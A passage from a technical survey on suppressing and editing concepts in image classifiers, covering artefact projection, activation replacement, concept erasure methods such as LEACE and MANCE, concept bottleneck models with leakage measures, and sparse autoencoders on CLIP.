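The size of the change depends on how far the image lies from the concept-free average and on how much the direction separates the two classes. The edit can also be built into the next linear step by changing that step's weights and constant, because a fixed projection followed by a fixed linear map is also a linear map. In earlier layers the margin formula is only an approximation.

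### Class Artifact Compensation

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, built a full correction procedure around the resetting formula. Clever Hans was a Berlin horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his examiner's body language. A Clever Hans artefact is a spurious concept in the training data that lets a network get the right answer in a similar way. They used four datasets: a version of the MNIST handwritten digits in which colour revealed the class, ImageNet, Adience (faces), and ISIC 2019 (skin lesions).

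The artefacts have to be found first. For this Anders and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from a class's logit and divides it backwards through the network. If unit $j$ adds up contributions $z_{ij}$ from the units below it, then unit $i$ receives the share

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

The shares at the pixels form a heatmap of what supported the prediction. Clustering the heatmaps within each class shows which classes have heatmaps that fall into clearly separate groups. For example, a group of images whose heatmaps all highlight the same corner may share a watermark there.

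There are two ways to neutralise an identified artefact. The augmentative method adds it to images of other classes and continues training, so that the artefact no longer indicates one class. The projective method leaves the weights unchanged and inserts the resetting formula as an extra step at one layer, with $v$ taken from a linear support vector machine (a type of classifier).

Anders and colleagues illustrate the projective version with a two-dimensional classifier. Two classes differ only in height, but some points of class A also carry an artefact that shifts them to the right. Training tilts the boundary because being far to the right predicts class A. The projection removes the effect of horizontal position, so the boundary is level again. Its height depends on the reference point $\bar z$. If $\bar z$ is the mean of the clean points of class A, the boundary sits somewhat closer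 to class A than to class B. Including the artefact points in the mean moves the boundary towards the middle.

Anders and colleagues model the artefact at the layer where the network represents it most distinctly. This is sensible for estimating $v$, since a probe can't find a good direction for something the layer hardly represents. But it doesn't show that later layers use that direction, or that nothing else lies along it. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the projective version rests on two strong assumptions. All other concepts must lie in directions orthogonal to $v$, and images without the artefact must barely vary along $v$. If both held, the edit would leave clean images almost untouched.

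### Replacing a band-aid with skin

An experiment on band-aids avoids the need for a direction by editing a place instead. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From "Where" to "What"*, trained a VGG-16 on the ISIC lesions. They had developed Concept Relevance Propagation, which restricts the backward division of the logit to chosen channels and so gives a heatmap for one channel at a time. For a photograph with a yellow band-aid, the most relevant channel in features.28 responded to colourful band-aids. In features.0 the most relevant channel responded to yellow. (These are the names a common software library gives to the layers. Features.28 is the last convolutional layer, the one Bau and colleagues called conv5_3, and features.0 is the first.)

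They then took 25 photographs with band-aids and replaced the activations under the band-aid. The replacement came from an image that showed only skin, with each channel averaged over all positions. Writing $Z$ for the band-aid image's activations, $\bar Z_s$ for the averaged skin activations and $M$ for a mask that is one over the band-aid and zero elsewhere, the edit is

$$Z(\alpha) = Z + \alpha\, M \circ (\bar Z_s - Z),$$

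where $\circ$ multiplies position by position. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 fades the band-aid out gradually.

The average score for melanocytic nevus, the common benign mole, fell as skin replaced the band-aid in the activations at features.28. The prediction changed in some images, and the band-aid channels became less relevant to the result. When Achtibat and colleagues made the reverse edit, copying band-aid activations into 160 photographs without a band-aid, the score for nevus rose more than any other. Because the two edits had opposite effects, the drop is less likely to have come merely from disturbing the activations.

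To try other depths, they made the skin replacement on a single photograph at features.0, features.10 (the fifth of the thirteen convolutional layers) and features.28. They compared the sizes of the effects only for insertion, again on a single photograph, where the class score changed more the closer the edit was to the input. When they inserted band-aids into all 160 photographs at the three layers, the effects were broadly similar, and the nevus score rose each time. The evidence that the early edit is stronger is therefore weak, but there is clearly no sign that it is too early to work.

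A regional edit can work at the first layer even though that layer has no band-aid concept to suppress. Each position in features.0 depends on a patch of three by three pixels, so the activations under the mask hold nearly all the information about the band-aid that the network will receive. Replacing them is close to painting over the band-aid with plain skin colour before the image enters the network. By features.28, positions outside the mask also hold some information about the band-aid, which the edit doesn't remove. This would explain a stronger effect near the input, though Achtibat and colleagues did not test this.

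Editing whole channels at the same depth would have quite a different effect, because zeroing the "yellow" channel in features.0 would remove yellow everywhere in the image, including from the lesion. To study how widely channels are shared, Achtibat and colleagues switched them off in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, using 250 images. In features.28, switching off the 14 most relevant of 512 channels lowered the network's confidence by 85% on average. When they started with the least relevant channels, they could switch off about 508 before confidence fell that far. In features.0 and features.14, confidence fell more slowly than in features.28 when the most relevant channels were switched off first, and began to fall earlier when the least relevant were switched off first. They attribute this to simple features, such as edges and colour gradients, that many classes share and that can partly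 substitute for one another.

### Hurdles and stripes

Even a channel in a late layer can have several uses. In another VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, Achtibat and colleagues found a channel that responded to white lettering. The network used it to recognise safes, because many photographs of safes carried a watermark. It also contributed to predictions of "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", whose photographs had similar watermarks. But the channel responded to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs too, where it was legitimately useful. Removing it would therefore eliminate the watermark shortcut for some classes but also take away a legitimate feature from others.

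In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues object to projecting a concept out of every image mainly because this can also remove information the network needs. They give the example of a horse classifier that has learned to rely on the hurdles in show-jumping photographs. Hurdles have stripes, so suppressing "hurdle" also weakens "stripes", which the network needs to tell a zebra from a horse. The example combines two problems. A concept can be spurious for one class and informative for another, so removing it would do damage even if the direction captured it perfectly. The direction may also overlap with other concepts, and then the edit removes part of those too.

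In the invented lesion classifier, one photograph of pale skin without a band-aid has activation $(1.7, 1.6)$. Its component along $v$ is 2.3, above the clean average of 1.5, because pale skin and band-aids produce slightly similar activations at this layer. The margin for "benign" is 0.45. Resetting the component lowers the margin by 0.88, to −0.43, so the network now predicts melanoma.

Bareeva and colleagues found that real clean images vary along the artefact's direction. In a ResNet18 trained on ISIC, clean images with pale skin or white patches also had high values along the direction for "reflection", a bright spot of light on the skin. They had estimated the direction from pairs of images with and without an added reflection, so carelessly chosen examples are unlikely to fully explain this overlap.

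A second test used FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds. Bareeva and colleagues added a green box to a third of the training images of class 0 and relabelled those images as class 1, so that the network would learn to predict class 1 whenever the box was present. Class 1 images without the box then also had high values along the green-box direction. This is unsurprising, since the training encouraged the network to represent the box and class 1 similarly.

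### Suppressing only when a condition holds

Their remedy is to leave most images alone. The network first classifies the image normally. If a condition holds, the later layers run again on the edited activations; otherwise the first answer stands. Bareeva and colleagues tested three conditions:

- The predicted class is one that the artefact goes with in the training data.
- A separate detector finds the artefact in the image.
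- Both of these hold.

For several artefacts at once, they collect the directions as the columns of a matrix $V$ and reset the activation's component in the whole space those columns span:

$$h' = h - V (V^\top V)^{-1} V^\top (h - \bar z).$$

They suppressed the concepts of band-aids, skin markers and reflections on the ISIC lesion images. Band-aids are correlated with nevus, reflections with benign keratosis, and skin markers with both. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean test images and on a test set with a reflection added to every image.

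| When the edit applies | ResNet18, clean | ResNet18, reflection | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, reflection | EfficientNet-B0, clean | EfficientNet-B0, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 83.3 | 50.1 | 79.5 | 20.1 | 85.3 | 57.9 |
| Always | 61.0 | 45.1 | 63.8 | 56.8 | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| Class matches | 83.3 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 47.7 | 78.6 | 65.7 |
| Artefact detected | 83.0 | 46.2 | 79.2 | 27.6 | 83.5 | 59.8 |
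| Both | 83.0 | 50.3 | 79.2 | 27.4 | 84.4 | 63.0 |

Constant suppression lowered accuracy on clean images by 16 to 34 points. The damage to EfficientNet-B0 is probably worse than its accuracy suggests. Its F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, fell from 82.0% to 8.5%. Averaged over eight diagnoses, an F1 score of 8.5% is what a network with 51.5% accuracy would get by giving every lesion the same diagnosis.

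When both conditions were required, clean accuracy returned to within a point of the original in all three networks. The gain on images with reflections was much less consistent. In ResNet18 it was 0.2 points, and requiring only detection gave lower accuracy than no edit. In VGG-16 constant suppression gained 36.7 points, while requiring both conditions gained only 7.3. Bareeva and colleagues explain that the conditions sometimes fail to trigger when they should. The heatmaps are consistent with this explanation. In VGG-16, the share of relevance that fell on the reflection was 46.3% without an edit, 21.1% with constant suppression and 38.7% with both conditions. Matching the class alone looks like the better choice in ResNet18 and VGG-16, although in EfficientNet-B0 it lowered accuracy on clean images by 6.7 points.

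In the green-box results for ResNet18, constant suppression raised accuracy on images with the box from 12.1% to 100%, but clean accuracy fell from 98.8% to 40.1%, and the F1 score on clean images was 28.6%. These numbers are consistent with a network that predicts class 0 for every image. All the birds with a green box belong to class 0, so the 100% accuracy may not mean that suppression removed the box's influence. Under the detection condition, accuracy was 97.6% on clean images and 97.0% on images with the box, so the edit does seem to have removed the box's influence in that case.

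In VGG-16, the same constant edit apparently pushed every prediction the other way, to "class 1", and accuracy on images with the box fell from 27.3% to zero. No condition fixed this. Matching the class restored accuracy on clean images to 98.8%, but accuracy on images with the box only returned to 27.3%, the same as without the edit. A condition can protect images that don't need the correction, but it can't help the images that do if the projection itself fails.

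Suppressing more concepts also lowers accuracy on clean images further. In a version of FunnyBirds with ten classes, Bareeva and colleagues added up to ten background objects to half of the training images of one class. Suppressing all ten directions in ResNet18 lowered clean accuracy from 93.3% to 3.6%, but it stayed at 93.3% when suppression was limited by both conditions. Each extra direction removes another dimension that the ten classes may have been using, so sparing clean images matters most when many concepts are suppressed.

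### Erasing what a linear probe can find

One projection may also remove too little. Suppose the average activations of images with and without band-aids differ by $(2, 1)$ in two channels, but the second channel is so noisy that the probe relies only on the first. Projecting out the first channel leaves a difference of $(0, 1)$, and a new probe trained on the edited activations can detect it.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), published in 2020, deals with this by repeating the projection. It trains a linear probe, projects out the probe's normal vector, and trains a new probe on the result, until linear probes do little better than guessing the more common answer. Each round removes a dimension, which may also carry other information. Bareeva and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues (2022), who found that INLP can remove features the task needs along with the spurious ones.

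LEACE, from 2023, gets there in one step. It applies a single affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant, that removes the difference between the two averages. The reason this defeats a least-squares probe is short. Such a probe learns only from the covariance between the activations and the labels. For a yes-or-no concept that occurs in a fraction $p$ of the images,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h, y) = p(1-p)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

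where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations with and without the concept. Once the averages are equal, the covariance is zero and the best such probe gives every image the same score.

LEACE's guarantee is weaker in earlier layers. If the edit is immediately before the logits, everything that follows is linear, so making the average activations equal with and without the concept also makes each class's average logit equal, though single images can still differ. After an earlier edit, the rest of the network is nonlinear and may still detect the concept. For example, suppose a channel is −1 or +1 equally often when a band-aid is present and always 0 when it is absent. Both averages are zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but two ReLUs can still detect the band-aid because $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$ is 1 when it is present and 0 when it isn't.

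### Staying near natural activations

Removing the traces of a concept that projection leaves behind requires an edit that follows a nonlinear probe, and such an edit can do more damage to other concepts. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) propose in *MANCE* to limit this damage by keeping edited activations close to those that real inputs produce. They assume that natural activations fill only a thin, curved region of the activation space. A step out of that region may damage information that a step within it would preserve.

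MANCE edits each activation in many small rounds. It trains a small neural network to predict the concept and takes the gradient $u$ of its output, scaled to length one. It then finds the natural activations nearest to the one being edited and uses principal component analysis to get the main directions in which these neighbours vary. Call these directions the columns of $B$, with spreads $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_r$. The gradient is projected onto them and weighted by the spreads:

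$$d = B\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,B^\top u, \qquad \hat u = d / \lVert d \rVert, \qquad h' = h - \lambda\,(\hat u^\top h)\,\hat u.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the last formula is the ordinary projection, except that the direction varies by image and by round. MANCE chooses $\lambda$ so that no step exceeds a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbours. In the tests on language models, $\lambda$ averaged about 29, so the edit often pushed the component well past zero. MANCE retrains the probe from scratch every eight rounds, because removing the most obvious traces of a concept can expose others.

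For their image tests, Avitan and colleagues used CLIP's last-layer embeddings of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, such as "male" or "wearing lipstick". They erased each attribute in turn, then trained a new nonlinear probe to detect it. They also measured how well probes could still detect five other attributes. The probe for the erased attribute still scored 4 to 7 points above guessing after INLP and LEACE, but close to guessing after the strongest version of MANCE, which first applies LEACE and a correction for differences in covariance.

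Correlated attributes made the task harder. The method kept the loss on other attributes to three points or less for all 40 targets when those attributes were the least correlated with the target, and for 34 targets when they were the most correlated. Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear method, did so for 29 and 15 targets, respectively.

To test whether staying near natural activations was responsible, Avitan and colleagues ran a version without that restriction on language models, using steps of similar scale. It left 6 to 10 points of readable information, compared with at most 1.6 for the restricted version. This is fairly good evidence that the restriction helps, at least for hiding a concept from probes. The restricted version is slow, taking about eight minutes for one concept on a fast graphics processor, while LEACE takes seconds.

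None of these tests ran a classifier on the edited activations, so they don't measure how many predictions would change. The method may also work less well for spurious concepts. Avitan and colleagues note that their estimate of the natural region gets worse where natural activations are sparse. If nearly every water bird in the data was photographed on water, there are few natural activations for a water bird on land, and the edit would need to move activations into that sparse region.

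## Editing concept scores in bottleneck models and ordinary networks

Projection requires finding the direction that represents a concept in a trained network. A concept bottleneck model makes this search unnecessary because one of its layers is trained to output one score per named concept. The network computes the class from these scores alone.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, brought this older idea back into use. They tried it on knee X-rays, where the network grades osteoarthritis, and on photographs of birds, where the concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Every training image needs concept labels as well as a class label. The lower part of the network turns the image into predicted concept scores $\hat c$, and the upper part turns $\hat c$ into class scores. In the joint version of the training, both parts learn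 together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_y + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_c,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the error on the class, $\mathcal{L}_c$ the error on the concepts, and $\alpha$ the weight given to the concepts. A person who disagrees with a score can overwrite it, and the upper part then recomputes the class.

### Lowering one score

Take an invented bird classifier with three concepts. For a photograph of a tern it gives "hooked bill" a score of 0.9, "white belly" 0.7 and "black wings" 0.6. The class "albatross" has the weights 3, 1 and 1. The class "tern" has the weights 1, 2 and 1, plus a constant of 0.5. The logits are

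$$\text{albatross: } 2.7 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 4.0, \qquad \text{tern: } 0.9 + 1.4 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 3.4,$$

so the classifier wrongly answers "albatross". A birdwatcher can see that the bill is straight and sets that score to zero. The logits fall to 1.3 and 2.5, and the answer becomes "tern". A timid correction would have failed, because the two classes tie when the score reaches 0.6.

This is the same arithmetic as zeroing the snow channel in the last layer, but nobody had to find the channel first. The edit is predictable because no score feeds into another, so the other two don't change. But if the same blur in the photograph had also raised the "black wings" score, the birdwatcher would have to correct that score separately.

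### Editing an ordinary network through a probe

Most classifiers have no bottleneck, and training one usually takes concept labels for the whole training set. Laguna and colleagues let a person edit an ordinary network in the same terms, using only a small labelled validation set. They train a probe $q$ to predict all the concepts from the activation $h$ at one layer. The user then states the concept values $c'$ that the image should have. The method looks for an activation $h'$ that is close to $h$ and from which the probe predicts roughly those values:

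$$\min_{h'} \; \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c\big(q(h'), c'\big) + d(h, h').$$

Here $d$ is the ordinary distance between the two activations, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight agreement with the user gets relative to keeping the activations close. The rest of the network runs on $h'$.

Suppose a layer has two channels, and the probe gives "timid" the probability $\sigma(3h_1 + 4h_2 - 5)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. At $h = (1, 1)$, the number in brackets is 2 and the probability is 0.88. To lower the probability to 0.12, the number has to fall to −2. The nearest activation where it does is $(0.52, 0.36)$, at a distance of 0.8. With a single concept and a linear probe, the edit thus moves the activation along the probe's weight vector, as a projection does, but stops at the probability the user chose.

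The difference grows with several concepts. When the user changes only some of them, $c'$ keeps the probe's own predictions for the rest, so the objective penalises side effects on those. Suppose a second concept in the example depends only on the first channel, and the user wants to leave it unchanged. Then only the second channel can move, and the nearest solution is $(1, 0)$, at a distance of 1. This edit is larger, but it doesn't affect the second concept. The same approach would help with the hurdles and stripes from the horse example, but only if "stripes" were on the concept list.

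To correct the grizzly bear mistaken for an otter, the user looks at the probe's predictions and uses common sense to choose several concepts to change. The illustration shows "fierce", "timid", "muscle" and "walks". The correction would presumably raise "fierce" and lower "timid", so it is only partly a suppression. In another case, Laguna and colleagues apply the same procedure to a correctly recognised grizzly, editing the concepts until the network wrongly predicts "polar bear".

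### Training a network to respond

To measure how well a network responds to such edits, Laguna and colleagues compare its error before and after them. They call the average improvement "intervenability":

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_y(g_\ell(h), y) - \mathcal{L}_y(g_\ell(h'), y)\big].$$

In the tests, $c'$ contains the true values for a randomly chosen set of concepts. The result is positive when correcting these concepts improves the predictions and negative when it worsens them. Some true values are higher than the predicted ones and others are lower, so the measure combines the effects of raising and suppressing concept scores.

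A result near zero may occur because the network does not use the concepts, the probe predicts them badly, or the concepts have little to do with the class. It can also occur when the method works, because a network that already represents the concepts almost perfectly gains nothing from having them set to their true values.

The measure can also serve as a training goal. Laguna and colleagues edit a random half of the concepts for each validation image and train the upper part $g_\ell$ to predict the right class from $h'$. They keep the lower part fixed, so the activations it produces stay the same and the probe remains valid.

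The first test used synthetic data with 30 concepts. When the class depended on those concepts alone, correcting them helped the untuned network somewhat and a bottleneck model a great deal. The tuned network came close to the bottleneck model. When the class also depended on 90 hidden concepts, ordinary networks did better than the bottleneck model, and tuning kept that advantage while making the edits more effective. The procedure still worked with 0.5% of the original validation set.

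Edits also helped untuned networks on Animals with Attributes 2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 species with 85 attributes. After tuning, these networks did better than the bottleneck models. But every photograph of a species in this dataset has the same attributes, so entering the true attributes comes close to giving the network the correct species. The bird photographs have the same problem.

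In a harder test, the network classified chest X-rays by whether they showed any finding. The concepts were 13 labels such as oedema and fracture. Correcting the concepts did not improve the untuned networks' predictions, even though the answer should follow almost directly from the labels. After tuning, the edits worked better than in the bottleneck model.

A poor probe does not fully explain the failure on X-rays. The probe's AUROC there (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was 0.743, against 0.716 on the first synthetic dataset, where editing the untuned network helped. Tuning also left the probe and its input activations unchanged, so the tuned and untuned networks received the same kind of edited activation. The untuned upper layers did not use the change effectively. Laguna and colleagues likewise suspect that these networks rely less on the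 listed findings.

A tuned network is therefore useful to a doctor who wants to correct it, but it reveals little about what the original network relied on, because its upper layers have learned to treat a shift along the probe's directions as reliable information about the image. When nothing was edited, tuning did not hurt performance on the X-rays (AUROC was 0.808, against 0.789 before tuning), but it visibly worsened performance on the birds.

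The effect of an edit also depends on the probe, the distance measure and $\lambda$. Nonlinear probes made edits more effective than linear ones on both the animal and the synthetic data. When distance was measured by the angle between activations, untuned networks responded less, and edits on the animal data were slightly harmful. A larger $\lambda$ always improved accuracy, but on the synthetic data it also pushed edited activations out of the region that natural ones occupy. Most stayed inside at $\lambda = 0.2$, but many were outside at 0.4. The main experiments used 0.8.

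In most of their image experiments, Laguna and colleagues edited the second of four fully connected layers on top of a ResNet18, which leaves only two layers for the change to pass through. They did not vary the layer, and it is an open question whether a probe-based edit would work as well inside the convolutional part.

### Setting neurons to their usual value

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2025), in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, edit ordinary networks without optimisation. They search the whole network for neurons whose activations hardly overlap between 200 images with a concept and 200 without it. They suppress the concept by setting each of these neurons to its median activation over the images without the concept, and raise it by using the median over the images with the concept.

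Their main test uses drawings of trains and a network that recognises "type A" trains. Under formal rules, a train is type A if it is empty or if it is a war train, meaning it has both a reinforced car and a passenger car. These rules determine what the answer should be after an edit. When suppressing a concept should have changed the answer, it did so in 100% of cases for "empty train" and "war train", 92% for "reinforced car" and 91% for "passenger car". Each edit changed between 11 and 21 of about two million neurons.

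The medians worked better than an earlier method that calculates the new values from a probe. Across all edits, both raising and suppressing, the answer was as expected in 98.0% of cases with medians and 89.7% with the probe. On real traffic signs, suppressing "black symbol" changed the answer as expected in 96.0% of cases, and suppressing "black band" did so in 94.7%.

Unlike scores in a bottleneck, concepts in these networks can affect one another. When de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite raised "empty train" in 1,000 pictures of trains with passenger cars, a separate probe stopped detecting passenger cars in 95.6% of them. Raising "passenger car" in pictures of empty trains removed "empty train" in only 2%. They conclude that the network learned the relation in one direction only. Alternatively, the passenger-car probe may have read some of the neurons that the edit overwrote.

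Most of the neurons De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite selected were in the fully connected layers, and those for the more abstract concepts were in the later ones. An edit of this kind can therefore change activations in several layers at once, wherever the concept is easiest to separate. They did not test how much each layer contributed.

### How hard to push

A bottleneck makes it easy to vary the strength of an edit. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They put two bottleneck layers on top of CLIP. One turns the image into scores for 4,751 concepts, and the other does the same for each class name. The model multiplies the two sets of scores concept by concept, and a class's logit is the scaled sum of its five largest products.

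Their main edit adds a fixed amount to the image scores of concepts that an object detector had labelled as present in each image. The amount is measured in units of $\delta$, the 90th percentile of all positive image scores. Two other edits suppress concepts. The first keeps the scores of the labelled concepts and sets all others to zero. The second sets the scores of labelled concepts to one and all others to zero, so it also discards the strength of every score. In the table, collateral damage is the share of originally correct predictions that became wrong.

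| Edit | Accuracy | Errors corrected | Collateral damage | Net change in correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.74% | – | – | – |
| Raise labelled concepts by $0.5\delta$ | 87.06% | 41.08% | 2.67% | +2,660 |
| Raise labelled concepts by $1\delta$ | 84.69% | 51.06% | 7.80% | +1,474 |
| Raise labelled concepts by $2\delta$ | 77.26% | 52.81% | 17.28% | −2,240 |
| Suppress unlabelled concepts | 50.73% | 26.96% | 43.96% | −15,506 |
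| Replace scores with ones and zeros | 49.41% | 45.71% | 49.76% | −16,162 |

The two rates apply to groups of very different sizes. The unedited model gets about 9,130 images wrong and 40,870 right, so an edit raises accuracy only if its collateral rate is below roughly 22% of its correction rate. The mild edit is well below that threshold. Going from the mildest edit to the strongest corrects about 1,070 more errors but breaks about 5,970 more correct predictions.

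This happens because, as the added amount grows, the original scores matter less and the edited scores approach a plain list of which concepts the detector found. The last edit in the table uses exactly that list and gives 49% accuracy, so the strong edits move partway towards that result. With birds, too, the mild edit raised accuracy, from 76.46% to 83.16%, and the strongest lowered it to 71.74%.

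Shi and colleagues also tested whether it mattered which concepts they raised. They shuffled the assignment of labels to scores, keeping the number of raised concepts per image and the overall frequency of each concept the same. With the mild edit, this lowered accuracy slightly on ImageNet, to 81.08%, and greatly on the birds, to 53.54%. The gain therefore came from raising the right scores.

But the concept labels may reflect the image's class as much as its content. The detector searched each training image only for concepts on a list drawn up for its true class, and the test labels seem to come from the same procedure. If so, every raised concept is one associated with the correct answer. In a nearly identical model, Shi and colleagues removed the scores of all concepts that were not on the true class's list. Accuracy rose from 81.91% to 86.46%, almost as much as with the mild edit. Shuffling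 the labels also destroys this information about the class, so the control cannot show how much of the gain came from describing the image more accurately.

The same comparison helps explain why the first suppressing edit did so badly. It removed the concepts outside the class's list, which would have helped on its own, but it also removed the concepts on the list that the detector had not found. Many correct predictions must have depended on these undetected concepts. Either the detector had missed concepts that were present in the images, or the scores were high for other reasons.

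Removing the concepts that contributed most to each prediction is a more direct test of suppression. Accuracy fell to 59.91% without the top concept, 12.87% without the top three and 3.86% without the top five. Removing three random concepts that supported the prediction left accuracy at 47.80%. The effects are large partly because of the model's design. Each class's logit is the sum of only five products and, according to Shi and colleagues, only about ten concepts are candidates for any one prediction.

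They also suppressed a concept on the class side. The model classified one picture as "barbershop" because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the picture showed no such sign. Setting that concept to zero in the scores for the class name corrected the prediction. This edit changes what counts as evidence for "barbershop", so it would affect every picture if left in place.

### Suppressing the signs of a deepfake

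In *DF-CBM*, Tsoumplekas, Vanian and colleagues (2026) use a much smaller bottleneck to detect manipulated photographs of faces. Its six concepts are each a visible sign of manipulation, and a linear classifier uses them to classify the face as real or fake. To choose realistic values for an edit, they record each concept's raw score over the training images and use the 1st percentile for "absent" and the 99th for "present".

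When the model calls a real face fake, they suppress the concepts one after another by setting each to its 1st percentile, keeping every earlier edit in place. When it calls a fake face real, they raise the concepts to their 99th percentiles in the same way. In the one example they show of a real face, the first suppression left "real" and "fake" nearly tied, and later ones gradually shifted the prediction to "real". In the one example of a fake face, the first edit changed the answer.

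Since the last step is linear, lowering all six concept scores must move the answer towards "real" as long as their weights for "fake" are positive. The two examples therefore illustrate how the model works more than they test it. They don't show how often the edits would succeed or what they would do to images the model already gets right. The percentiles keep each score within its usual range, but real images may rarely have all six scores at their lowest values at once.

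### What a score carries besides its name

The effect of lowering a score is exact, but how to interpret that effect depends on what information the score contains. Suppose albatrosses and petrels both have hooked bills, and a bottleneck model gives albatrosses a score of 0.95 for this concept and petrels 0.75. Both scores are correct if anything above 0.5 counts as "yes", but the upper layers can use the difference between them to distinguish the two birds. If someone sets the score to zero and the prediction changes, the reason may be the loss of information about the bill or the loss of this extra information about the species.

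Researchers call this leakage. It is hard to notice because it does not directly affect the model's performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. That paper tests for leakage by predicting the class once from the true values of a set of concepts and once from the model's scores for them. If the scores predict the class better than the true values do, they must contain extra information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leaked information about the class from leaked information about other concepts. Suppressing a score removes more than the named concept if the score also contains extra information about the class, and too little if other scores contain traces of the concept.

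Measurements suggest that even plain bottleneck models leak. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposed one measure for leaked information about the class and another for information shared between concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied such measures to four designs. The plain bottleneck model scored 0.0523 on the first and 0.0124 on the second, where zero means no leakage. Another design scored almost zero on both, but only because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore does not prove that a model's predictions depend on its concepts. These figures come from a single training run.

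*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) measures how well a new classifier can reproduce a model's predictions from the model's concept scores. In one test on the bird photographs, a gap of 3.61 percentage points remained between a plain bottleneck model and the new classifier. According to the audit, part of this gap may come from training, because the model's upper layers were trained together with the rest of the model and the new classifier was not.

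The problem gets worse as the list of concepts grows. Shi and colleagues note that with enough scores, even randomly chosen ones let a linear classifier reproduce the original network's predictions. They therefore count only five concepts per prediction, which limits how much extra information can reach the class but cannot ensure that each score measures the concept it is named after. The deepfake detector's scores also match their names only loosely: the balanced accuracy of its concept predictions was 67.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

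Leakage may also explain why replacing concept scores with their true values sometimes makes predictions worse. Laguna and colleagues saw this on synthetic data with hidden concepts, using bottleneck models built on top of already trained networks. The original scores probably carried information about the hidden concepts, which the correction removed. Shi and colleagues attribute their poor result with ones and zeros to other causes, mainly that the scores' strengths were lost and that the detector missed some concepts.

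### The price of a named layer

A bottleneck usually lowers accuracy somewhat, because information the concepts leave out can affect the predicted class only through leakage. On ImageNet, Shi and colleagues' model reached 81.9%, against 83.9% for a linear classifier on CLIP's ordinary features. On the bird images, where fine distinctions matter more, their model reached 75.0% and the linear classifier 84.5%. The deepfake detector had an average AUROC of 0.897 on unfamiliar kinds of manipulation, while the best detector without a bottleneck reached 0.978.

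In a bottleneck model, a person can suppress a concept without searching for it and can calculate the effect on every class in advance, at least when the part above the concept scores is linear. This is useful for someone building a new classifier that they want to be able to correct. It doesn't help someone find out whether an existing classifier relies on a concept such as snow, because training a bottleneck produces a different network, which can rely on different concepts.

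The design also fixes the layer at which concepts can be edited. Both models from 2026 place the bottleneck after CLIP's image encoder, so a suppressed score passes through almost no later computation, and no later layer can recompute it from the image. Moving the bottleneck to an earlier block would require training another model and limiting its concepts to those the earlier block can already represent.

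## Suppressing sparse-autoencoder features layer by layer in CLIP

A concept bottleneck provides named scores to edit, but only in a network built around them. A sparse autoencoder adds a similar list of scores to a trained network. It can be attached to any layer, needs no concept labels and doesn't change the network's weights, so researchers can suppress one concept at each layer of the same network in turn. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, did this for all twelve blocks of CLIP's image encoder.

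### A wide code that is mostly zeros

An autoencoder is a small network that turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Here the input is one token's activation $h$ at a chosen layer. The encoder computes the code $u$, and the decoder computes the rebuilt activation $\hat h$:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = \sum_j u_j v_j + b.$$

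Each entry $u_j$ of the code has two directions in activation space. The encoder's weights for $u_j$ are its reading direction, which measures how much of a concept is present. The vector $v_j$ is its writing direction, along which the activation moves when more of the concept appears.

In the autoencoders of Joseph and colleagues, 768 activation values become a code with 49,152 entries. A code this wide could copy its input without separating any concepts, so training also penalises active entries. It minimises

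$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j u_j,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A "Top-K" autoencoder has no penalty but keeps only the $K$ largest entries. With the penalty, 300 to 700 entries were typically active for each image patch, or about 1% of the code.

People name an entry from the image patches that activate it most, as they do with CRAFT's concepts. One entry responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) found that entries match single concepts much better than a model's original units do. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues had people rate entries and original units without telling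 them which were which. The entries were easier to interpret at every layer.

A feature's name can still be wrong. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) point out in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that attention mixes information from the whole image, so the patch where a feature is most active need not contain what activated it.

### Lowering an entry and keeping the rest

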